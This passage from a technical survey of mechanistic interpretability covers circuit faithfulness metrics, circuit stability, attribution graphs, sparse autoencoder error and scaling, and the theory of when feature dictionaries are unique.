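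The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Dividing first also produces outliers, because the denominator is near zero on prompts where the model barely prefers either name. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. But averaging first hides a problem, because the circuit's overshoots on some prompts offset its undershoots on others. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

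Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs to test whether any of the ablation methods is the correct one. One program calculates, at each position, what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". In the compiled model, the only useful information one edge carries is each token's position. Resample ablation preserves that information, because positions are the same in every input, so the edge seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the edge seems essential. Earlier researchers had graded three automated circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation answer, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. One of the three already worked on edges, and Miller and colleagues adjusted the other two to do the same. When they graded the methods against the resampling answer, all three recovered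 the circuit perfectly.

The right ablation therefore depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the names circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation for those who only want to know what determines which of the two names it predicts. This is a good reason for scores to differ between methods, but it does not explain why they vary between prompts under a single method.

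### Circuits that change with the sample

The same sensitivity affects the search for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examined it in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using the names task and two others. In GPT-2 Small, they patched every edge on every prompt and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Patching this many edges is too slow for larger models, so researchers usually estimate each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. With these estimates, the variation often exceeded the average effect.

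A circuit-finding program averages each edge's score over a dataset and keeps the highest-ranked edges, so small changes in the scores can change which edges it keeps. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, which repeats some prompts and omits about a third. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that average, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts or generating new ones changed the circuits less, with averages of about 0.8. Circuits in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were less stable than those in GPT-2 Small.

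Changing the settings had larger effects. One task requires the model to complete a date with a later year than the one given. In the Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, giving an index of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low score, since the index for circuits of 10 and 28 edges cannot exceed 0.36. But the two circuits' answers differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either circuit. On the names task, the overlap fell as low as a single edge. That result is less informative because the circuits, which all had 12 edges or fewer, did not reproduce the model's behaviour. Their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

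Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8. They acknowledge that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a changing periphery could still have a stable core. Because there are no agreed standards, Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims on five separate dimensions.

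### From one set of prompts to another

A circuit found on one set of prompts may fail on another because patching and mean ablation miss whatever stays constant within the set. If every prompt mentions two people, a component that counts people is left out of the circuit, although it may matter when a third person appears. Averaging results over prompts can also combine two routes into one circuit, even if the model never uses both on the same prompt.

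*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests transfer directly, by finding GPT-2 circuits for one variant of the names task and scoring them on others. With one popular search method and 5% of the model's edges, a circuit found on two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. A circuit found on three-person prompts scored −0.85 on those prompts and −0.03 on two-person prompts. Because neither circuit scored well even on the prompts it came from, these results are stronger evidence that the search method fails at that size than that good circuits fail to transfer.

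Researchers also need to check what a circuit does when the model is wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of the names prompts right. A faithful circuit should get the other 20% wrong, as the model did, but a high average logit difference does not show that it does.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic traced how a model produces one token on one prompt, instead of looking for one circuit behind a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

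They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents at layer ℓ′ read the residual stream there and help to rebuild the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The rebuilt output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the latents' activations and W(ℓ′→ℓ) their output directions. Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version, with 10 million latents, had the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text, with its many easy tokens, is probably higher.

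A 50% match is too low for explaining a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the error at every layer and position,

e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each earlier one) and the denominators used in normalisation at the values they had in the original run. The local model now gives exactly the original's output. This is true by construction and would hold however bad the transcoder was, because the error terms would simply be larger.

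With those values frozen, latents affect one another linearly. A source latent s with activation a_s, connected to a target t by weight w_st, contributes a_s × w_st to t's input. These contributions sum to t's total input before its activation threshold is applied. An attribution graph shows them as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there.

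For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". It also has a direct path from the Dallas latents to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer path in the original model by suppressing the Texas latents and activating latents for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

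Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error nodes. The completeness score, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion, is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and latents, with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. It is lower because the untraced share grows with each step. If 80% of the input at each step comes from known sources, only 51% can be traced through three steps. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement was only 0.37. In an outside test, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports average completeness of 0.83 and average replacement of 0.53 for simplified graphs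 of two prompts about capitals.

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. In one graph, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, keeping 55 gave 0.70 and keeping 27 gave 0.58. They then group related latents by hand and diagram the groups they find most interesting. They deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as latents that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

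### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Freezing attention is one reason a graph can fail to explain a behaviour. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this is because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option, but not to any step that identifies 1945 as the right year.

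Errors can also hide the whole computation. The model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive latents, which some explanations need. The model seems to have "can't answer" latents that are on by default and that familiar names switch off, so explaining an invented answer requires knowing why those latents were inactive.

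The latents may be too specific as well. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve, which makes it hard to tell when two graphs show the same mechanism.

Finally, the replacement model may reach the same output as the original model by different steps. *Circuit Tracing* checks for this by comparing the graphs' predictions with the effects of interventions on the original model. Across 20 prompts, a latent's predicted influence on another latent had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. This is encouraging, but the interventions used the same frozen attention patterns as the graphs, and this design nearly guarantees that a latent's direct effects will match. The main test is whether its effects through later steps also match. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the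 local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore caution against relying on the method for safety audits. If it found nothing wrong with a model, they would consider this only weak evidence of safety, because there is a good chance the graphs missed the relevant computation. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the field's open problems in 2026, and warn that safety guarantees based on partial understanding may fail unexpectedly.

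### Later versions

Attention was the most obvious thing to fix. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to, so researchers can split the score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each position. *Circuit Tracing* proposed this but noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. *CLT-Forge* (2026) cites a sequel, "Tracing attention computation through feature interactions", that takes up the problem.

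*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, though human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to the image generator FLUX.1. In a harder test than an error-corrected match, *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. The images were not identical to the originals but were qualitatively the same. This is good evidence that the transcoders capture what matters for the picture, but the test left attention unchanged, and similar pictures can come from different internal steps.

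Circuit explanations still contain error nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model matches the original model only on the prompt it was built for, because its error terms are specific to that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related case in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted circuits depended on error nodes that researchers could not interpret.

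### One token in a long answer

Both the names circuit and an attribution graph explain a single next token. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose a model chooses a method for a mathematics problem at token 300 and states its answer at token 2,000. A graph for token 2,000 might show the model copying a number from the line above. That explanation would be correct, but it would take the previous 1,999 tokens as given, including those in which the model chose the method and worked out the answer.

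Tracing every token would be slow. Lindsey and colleagues say it usually takes an hour or two to see the overall picture in a successful graph, so 2,000 graphs would take at least 2,000 hours, and someone would still have to connect them. Reasoning models also usually sample each token from their predicted probabilities, so explaining one answer does not show how likely the model was to reach the same conclusion by another route.

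*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) proposes analysing a model's reasoning sentence by sentence, describing sentences as the intermediate states of a reasoning trace. In one of its methods, the model continues from a given point 100 times, and researchers compare the final answers to see how much a particular sentence matters. This can show that a sentence announcing a plan largely settled the answer, but it does not explain how the model came to write that sentence, because the method treats the network as a black box.

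### Stricter tests

Ordinary ablation tests whether a circuit contains the right components, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher hypothesises which parts of the network matter and what information each carries. The test then replaces each activation with its value from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true.

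For example, suppose the hypothesis is that certain heads in GPT-2 Small convey only whether the repeated name came first or second. The researcher can then replace their output with their output on any other prompt in which the repeated name has the same position, even if the names differ. If performance drops, the heads must convey something else. The test applies the same rule to the inputs of those heads, and so on back to the start of the network. Chan's group tested the standard account of induction heads, in which pairs of heads find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The account recovered only part of a small model's performance, and the group had to add detail to recover most of it.

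Causal scrubbing treats every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers has an attention part and an MLP part, and a path can pass through or skip each part. This gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths, even without treating the attention heads separately. A hypothesis that contains mistakes can also pass the test if those mistakes cancel out.

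Compact proofs replace experiments with a mathematical guarantee of a model's minimum accuracy. Suppose a small transformer is meant to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, would establish its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Researchers who do understand the model can write a program that checks a few properties of its weights and derives a minimum accuracy over all inputs with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this grades an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, because a better explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum, a shorter proof or both. A wrong explanation cannot make the guarantee false, but it does weaken it, perhaps so much that it is useless.

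In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations to prove bounds on the performance of one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest number in a list. More mechanistic understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors", small deviations from the explanation with no describable pattern. A proof must allow for the worst case across all of them. If 1,000 such terms could each shift the output by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10, whereas shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would make the method more feasible for larger models but give up the certainty that distinguishes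 it.

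## How much of a network's activity do learned features miss?

Attribution graphs contain error nodes because learned dictionaries never reconstruct activations exactly. Researchers measure what a dictionary misses in three main ways. They calculate how much of the variation in the activations it leaves unexplained, they replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text, or they look for concepts that the model represents but the dictionary has no latent for.

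The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and E averages over tokens. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average.

A low FVU can hide an important omission. If the direction that determines whether a model answers yes or no accounts for 1% of the variance, a dictionary could miss it completely and still have an FVU of 0.01. FVU also depends on the total variance of the activations. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that the variance explained can improve with scale partly because this total grows, even as the reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour less well. Even a dictionary with a perfect score could explain nothing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues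 (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, and so reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time.

### Why "loss recovered" looks so good

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the activations at one layer with reconstructions, measure the new loss, and often report

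loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L_removed is the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.5 with the autoencoder and 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed. The autoencoder then recovers 9.5 of the 10-point increase, or 95%. But zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The remaining increase of 0.5 lowers the probability of the right token by about 39% (as a geometric average).

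We can also ask how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, the answer is a factor of

(2.5 / 2.0)^(1/0.05) = 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87

so the autoencoder that recovers 95% of the loss leaves a model no better than one trained with 87 times less compute. The factor depends heavily on the assumed exponent, and with 0.1 it would be about 9.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made this comparison for GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from five sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. But when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

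Nobody knows how loss converts into a number of features, so the 10% compute figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder found 10% of GPT-4's features. A model trained with a tenth of the compute still gets most easy tokens right. The figure also covers only one layer, whereas a circuit made of latents needs reconstructions at many layers, each with its own errors.

Even when the reconstruction is good, people may not understand the latents that produce it. Gao and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by automatically describing each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. They used the descriptions to simulate the latents' activations, decoded the result and inserted it into the model. This preserved more of the model's performance than a weak baseline based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. The token patterns are too crude to capture abstract latents, but the researchers also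 say that many of the activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

### Concepts with no latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

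The researchers then checked whether the dictionaries had latents for particular concepts. For each concept, they collected candidate latents, had a model describe them, and asked a person whether any description singled the concept out. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

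Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it came up. Chemical elements that were common in the training text almost always had one, and rare elements usually did not. The researchers found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. For all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below

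1 / (number of live latents)

A latent is dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were dead, which left 12 million live ones, so its threshold for representing a concept was a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Only 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, so better training methods could prevent some of these losses.

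The frequencies are approximate because the researchers counted names by searching for the word, and "lead" usually doesn't mean the metal. They also could not tell whether rare concepts were missing because they appeared less often in Claude's training data or in the dictionary's, since both were trained on similar text. The reconstruction may also capture a concept that has no latent of its own. As Templeton and colleagues note, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Counting missing latents therefore overstates how much information is lost, though someone searching for a New York City latent would not find one.

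Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, though they doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to put it. They also suspected that networks spread some features over several layers. A dictionary trained at the middle layer would then capture only the part of such a feature that earlier layers had computed.

### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

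If dictionaries mainly miss rare features, their errors should have a recognisable structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for this structure by trying to predict the error x − x̂ from the activation x with a linear map B.

Testing whether a linear map can predict the error from the activation can help distinguish a missing latent from one that fires only above a threshold. If an activation has three coordinates, (a, b, c), and the dictionary has no latent for the third, the reconstruction is (a, b, 0) and the error is (0, 0, c), which a linear map can compute exactly from the activation. If the dictionary does have a latent for the third coordinate, but it fires only when c is above 1, the error in that coordinate is c up to the threshold and 0 above it, which no linear map can match exactly.

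The researchers used about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model, and tested the maps on activations they had not used for fitting. Depending on the dictionary, a linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, and a linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation (cosine similarity of about 0.5), so the maps were not just correcting reconstructions that were uniformly too small.

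They call the part of the error that the linear map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Among dictionaries with the same number of active latents, wider ones had less linear error. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across very different widths. In other layers it fell somewhat with width, although there were too few dictionaries to be confident of this. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

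Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources:

- features the dictionary has not yet learned;
- a dense part of the activation, which might be noise or some non-linear code, that no small set of directions can capture;
- error that the autoencoder introduces by getting the directions or strengths of its own latents slightly wrong.

They tested this on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as real activations, deleted some of its latents to create missing features, and added noise either to the activations (the dense part) or to the autoencoder's output (the introduced error). Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. This suggests that linear error consists mostly of missing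 features and dense structure, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. But the method did not work on sums of random directions, so this interpretation depends on the reconstructions being realistic substitutes for activations.

Other results are consistent with this, though modest. An autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error, so omitting the nonlinear part also makes predictions worse.

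If the dictionary itself introduces the nonlinear error, some of what it appears to miss is distortion of features it has found, and a better way of choosing which latents to activate might reduce that error. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions fixed and replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error barely changed. The encoder is therefore probably not the main source of the nonlinear error, and inaccurate directions or dense structure are likelier explanations.

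### Are these errors worse than noise?

Errors of the same size in a model's activations can affect its predictions by different amounts. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that autoencoders systematically lose something the predictions depend on.

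Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result on about 2 million tokens but questioned the comparison with random noise. Random noise is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations. (Moving it towards another activation would also have subtracted part of the original, which tends to have a larger effect.) This more realistic disturbance generally changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoder's errors did. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers.

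Autoencoder errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other errors that resemble real differences between activations. But Gurnee's comparison still matters for interpreting an FVU, because an unexplained 10% of the variance does more damage than the same amount of random noise. The unexplained part lies largely in directions that the model uses.

The two measures can also give different results by design, because some autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these autoencoders generally reconstruct activations poorly but change the model's predictions little.

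### Would larger dictionaries close the gap?

The optimistic argument starts from rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, set it out with a simple model. Suppose every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough to capture it, and the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to

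i^−(1+α)

for some positive α. A dictionary with N latents does best by covering the N most common features. The loss from the features it leaves out is then proportional to N^−α. If α is 0.5, four times as many latents halve this loss, and there is no limit to how far it can fall. The argument fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that dictionaries pick up concepts roughly in order of frequency.

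Progress would still be slow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders that gives the FVU for n latents of which k are active:

L(n, k) = A(k) n^−α(k) + B(k)

With k = 32, their published coefficients give an exponent of about 0.16. At 16 million latents, the part of the FVU that depends on the number of latents is about 0.10, and halving it would take roughly 70 times as many latents, or more than a billion. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same FVU. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding every feature in every layer with 2024 methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

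The other term, B(k), is a floor that adding latents to the dictionary does not lower. At k = 32 it is about 0.20, twice the part of the error that more latents could reduce. Letting more latents be active at once lowers it slowly, to about 0.17 at k = 256. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. They inferred the floor by extrapolating beyond the dictionaries they trained, but the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in middle layers also suggests that a floor exists.

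Rare features alone would not produce a floor. Adding latents might also help less than expected because some features may take a range of values along a curve instead of being either present or absent. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. One latent can cover only a short arc accurately, so a dictionary can keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle among more and more latents. Michaud and colleagues call such structures feature manifolds, and worry that they could take up latents that would otherwise represent rare features.

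To work out when this happens, they suppose that the loss on a feature with nᵢ latents falls as nᵢ^−β, and ask how best to divide N latents among features of frequency pᵢ. At the best division, one more latent would help every feature equally, so pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for all of them. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, the gains from adding latents to a curve diminish slowly, and the few most common features take up most of the latents no matter how many latents there are. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, using ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features.

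A single curve can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and every other feature was either present or absent. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. Their experiments with artificial shapes gave mixed results. Autoencoders trained on points on a circle could use dozens of latents, and those trained on some other shapes could use thousands. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not divide up the shape, and extra latents soon stopped helping. The researchers call this arguably their most important observation, since real features may well vary in strength as well as in position along a curve.

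Templeton and colleagues' results also count against the worst case. The coverage curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided once the researchers adjusted for the number of live latents. If curves had absorbed almost all the extra latents, the largest dictionary should have covered far fewer concepts for its size than the smallest. The evidence covers only dictionaries with up to 12 million live latents and words with few other common meanings, so a milder version of the problem could have gone undetected.

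The floor may also differ between parts of a network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues established their formula at a single layer. It examines how the scaling varies between layers and links this variation to curved structure in the activations. If that link holds, researchers would need to know the shape of a layer's representations to predict how much a larger dictionary would help there.

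## Under what conditions is a feature dictionary unique?

Even a dictionary that reconstructed every activation perfectly would be one of infinitely many that do so. Write an activation vector with n dimensions as

x = Da

where the m columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions and the vector a, the code, lists how active each latent is. For any invertible m × m matrix R,

x = (DR⁻¹)(Ra)

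so DR⁻¹ is another dictionary, with Ra as its code. Suppose the code is (3, 1), so that x = 3d₁ + d₂. If R adds the second entry to the first, the code becomes (4, 1) and the directions become d₁ and d₂ − d₁. The sum 4d₁ + (d₂ − d₁) is still 3d₁ + d₂. More data would not help, because the two dictionaries agree on every input. To choose between them, researchers have to assume something about the codes.

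### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the entries of a, called sources, vary independently of one another. A standard use is separating two speakers' voices in recordings from two microphones.

If the entries only have to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, R can still be any rotation or reflection. Requiring independence can determine the rotation, depending on how the entries are distributed. If two independent entries are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points (a₁, a₂) fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45° gives coordinates that are uncorrelated but not independent, since a point at the extreme of one (a corner of the square) must be at zero on the other. But if both entries follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the data don't favour any rotation. Pierre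 Comon proved in 1994 that if D is square and invertible and at most one of the independent entries is Gaussian, independence determines D up to the order and scale of its columns.

Features of text are probably far from Gaussian, since most are absent most of the time. But a square D has no more directions than dimensions, which excludes superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes the same restriction in a more recent linear theorem. Related results show that the directions can be identified even when there are more sources than dimensions, but x alone then no longer determines the code. Independence is less plausible than non-Gaussianity, because a text about dogs is always about animals. Some theories of sparse autoencoders still assume independence. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, assumes that features are active independently of each other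 and with the same probability.

### Sparse codes for a known dictionary

Dictionary learning replaces independence with sparsity, the assumption that only a few entries of a are nonzero on any input. The easier case is finding the code for a given x when D is already known.

Whether an input x has a unique sparsest code in a dictionary D depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, give a short proof that a code with fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest possible and the only one that sparse. Suppose two different codes a and a′ both reconstruct x. Then D(a − a′) = 0, so the columns of D corresponding to the nonzero entries of a − a′ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. Since a − a′ has at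 most as many nonzero entries as a and a′ combined, if a has fewer than spark(D)/2, a′ must have more than spark(D)/2.

The earlier dictionary for the plane, with two axis directions and the diagonal between them, has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are linearly independent but the three together are not. Codes with a single active entry are therefore unique.

A matrix of random numbers with n rows and more than n columns almost surely has the largest possible spark, n + 1. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with that spark would make any code with up to 1,152 active latents unique, far more than sparse autoencoders use. But learned dictionaries are not random. If one contains latents for speech, for music and for the exact sum of those two directions, its spark is at most 3, regardless of dimension.

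Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it requires a search through combinations of columns. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns, is easier to compute. A code is guaranteed to be unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries. This allows up to five active entries when μ is 0.1, but only one when μ is 0.5. Codes with more active entries may still be unique, but this test cannot establish that.

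### Recovering the dictionary as well

Interpretability researchers know neither D nor a. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which the data determine both:

- every activation is exactly Da, with at most k active entries in a;
- the spark of D is greater than 2k;
- the data include enough examples of every combination of k latents, with strengths that vary freely within each combination.

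Any other dictionary with m columns that reconstructs the data from k-sparse codes must then be the same as D, except for the order and scale of its columns. This result does not assume that the other dictionary meets the spark condition.

The proof is geometric. With k = 2, all activations that use latents 1 and 2 lie in the plane through d₁ and d₂. A second dictionary has a limited number of pairs of latents, so given enough samples from that plane, some of them must use the same pair in the second dictionary, and that pair must span the same plane. The two dictionaries therefore define the same planes. The plane for latents 1 and 2 meets the plane for latents 1 and 3 in a single line, which is the direction d₁. The same argument works for larger k, with higher-dimensional spaces in place of planes.

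For random codes, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 samples from each combination of k latents are enough. The total is (k + 1) × C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 4,096 latents and 20 active at a time, that is about 10⁵⁵ samples, whereas Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and computer experiments suggest that much less data is often enough. Still, no corpus could come near covering every combination.

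Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax these conditions. They show that when the data contain a small amount of noise, the error in the recovered dictionary is at most proportional to the noise. Researchers can also recover part of the dictionary even if they overestimate its size. The paper proves a similar result for the dictionary that minimises the average number of active entries, which is close to what a sparse autoencoder does. It concludes that, given enough data, the problem is almost always well posed in Hadamard's sense.

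Their theorem does not require every combination of latents to occur, but the combinations that contain a given latent must have no other latent in common. "Dog" fails this condition if it never occurs without "animal". Every space that contains the "dog" direction then also contains the "animal" direction, so the spaces meet in a plane instead of a line, and the geometry does not determine which direction in that plane is "dog". "Almost always" refers to dictionaries and strengths drawn at random, with combinations that satisfy the condition.

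### When the number of features is unknown

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how many are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under its sparsity conditions, the smallest set of features that would produce the data can be identified from the data, even if there are more features than dimensions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume a true dictionary of M features, at most K of them active at once, whose directions are independent enough for x to determine the code. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary with sufficiently independent directions can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and one with fewer than M features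 must sometimes use at least 2K.

The requirement about strengths is easy to overlook. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something red, 10% contain a triangle, and, because the two are independent, 1% contain both. Separate latents for "red" and "triangle" average 0.2 active per picture. Adding a latent for "red triangle" lowers the average to 0.19, because pictures with both then need one active latent instead of two. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses this kind of example to show how an autoencoder can improve its score by learning a compound. The compound latent can replace the two separate ones if red and triangle are each simply present or absent. If their strengths vary separately, one fixed direction cannot reproduce every mixture of the two, so the saving disappears for most pictures that contain both.

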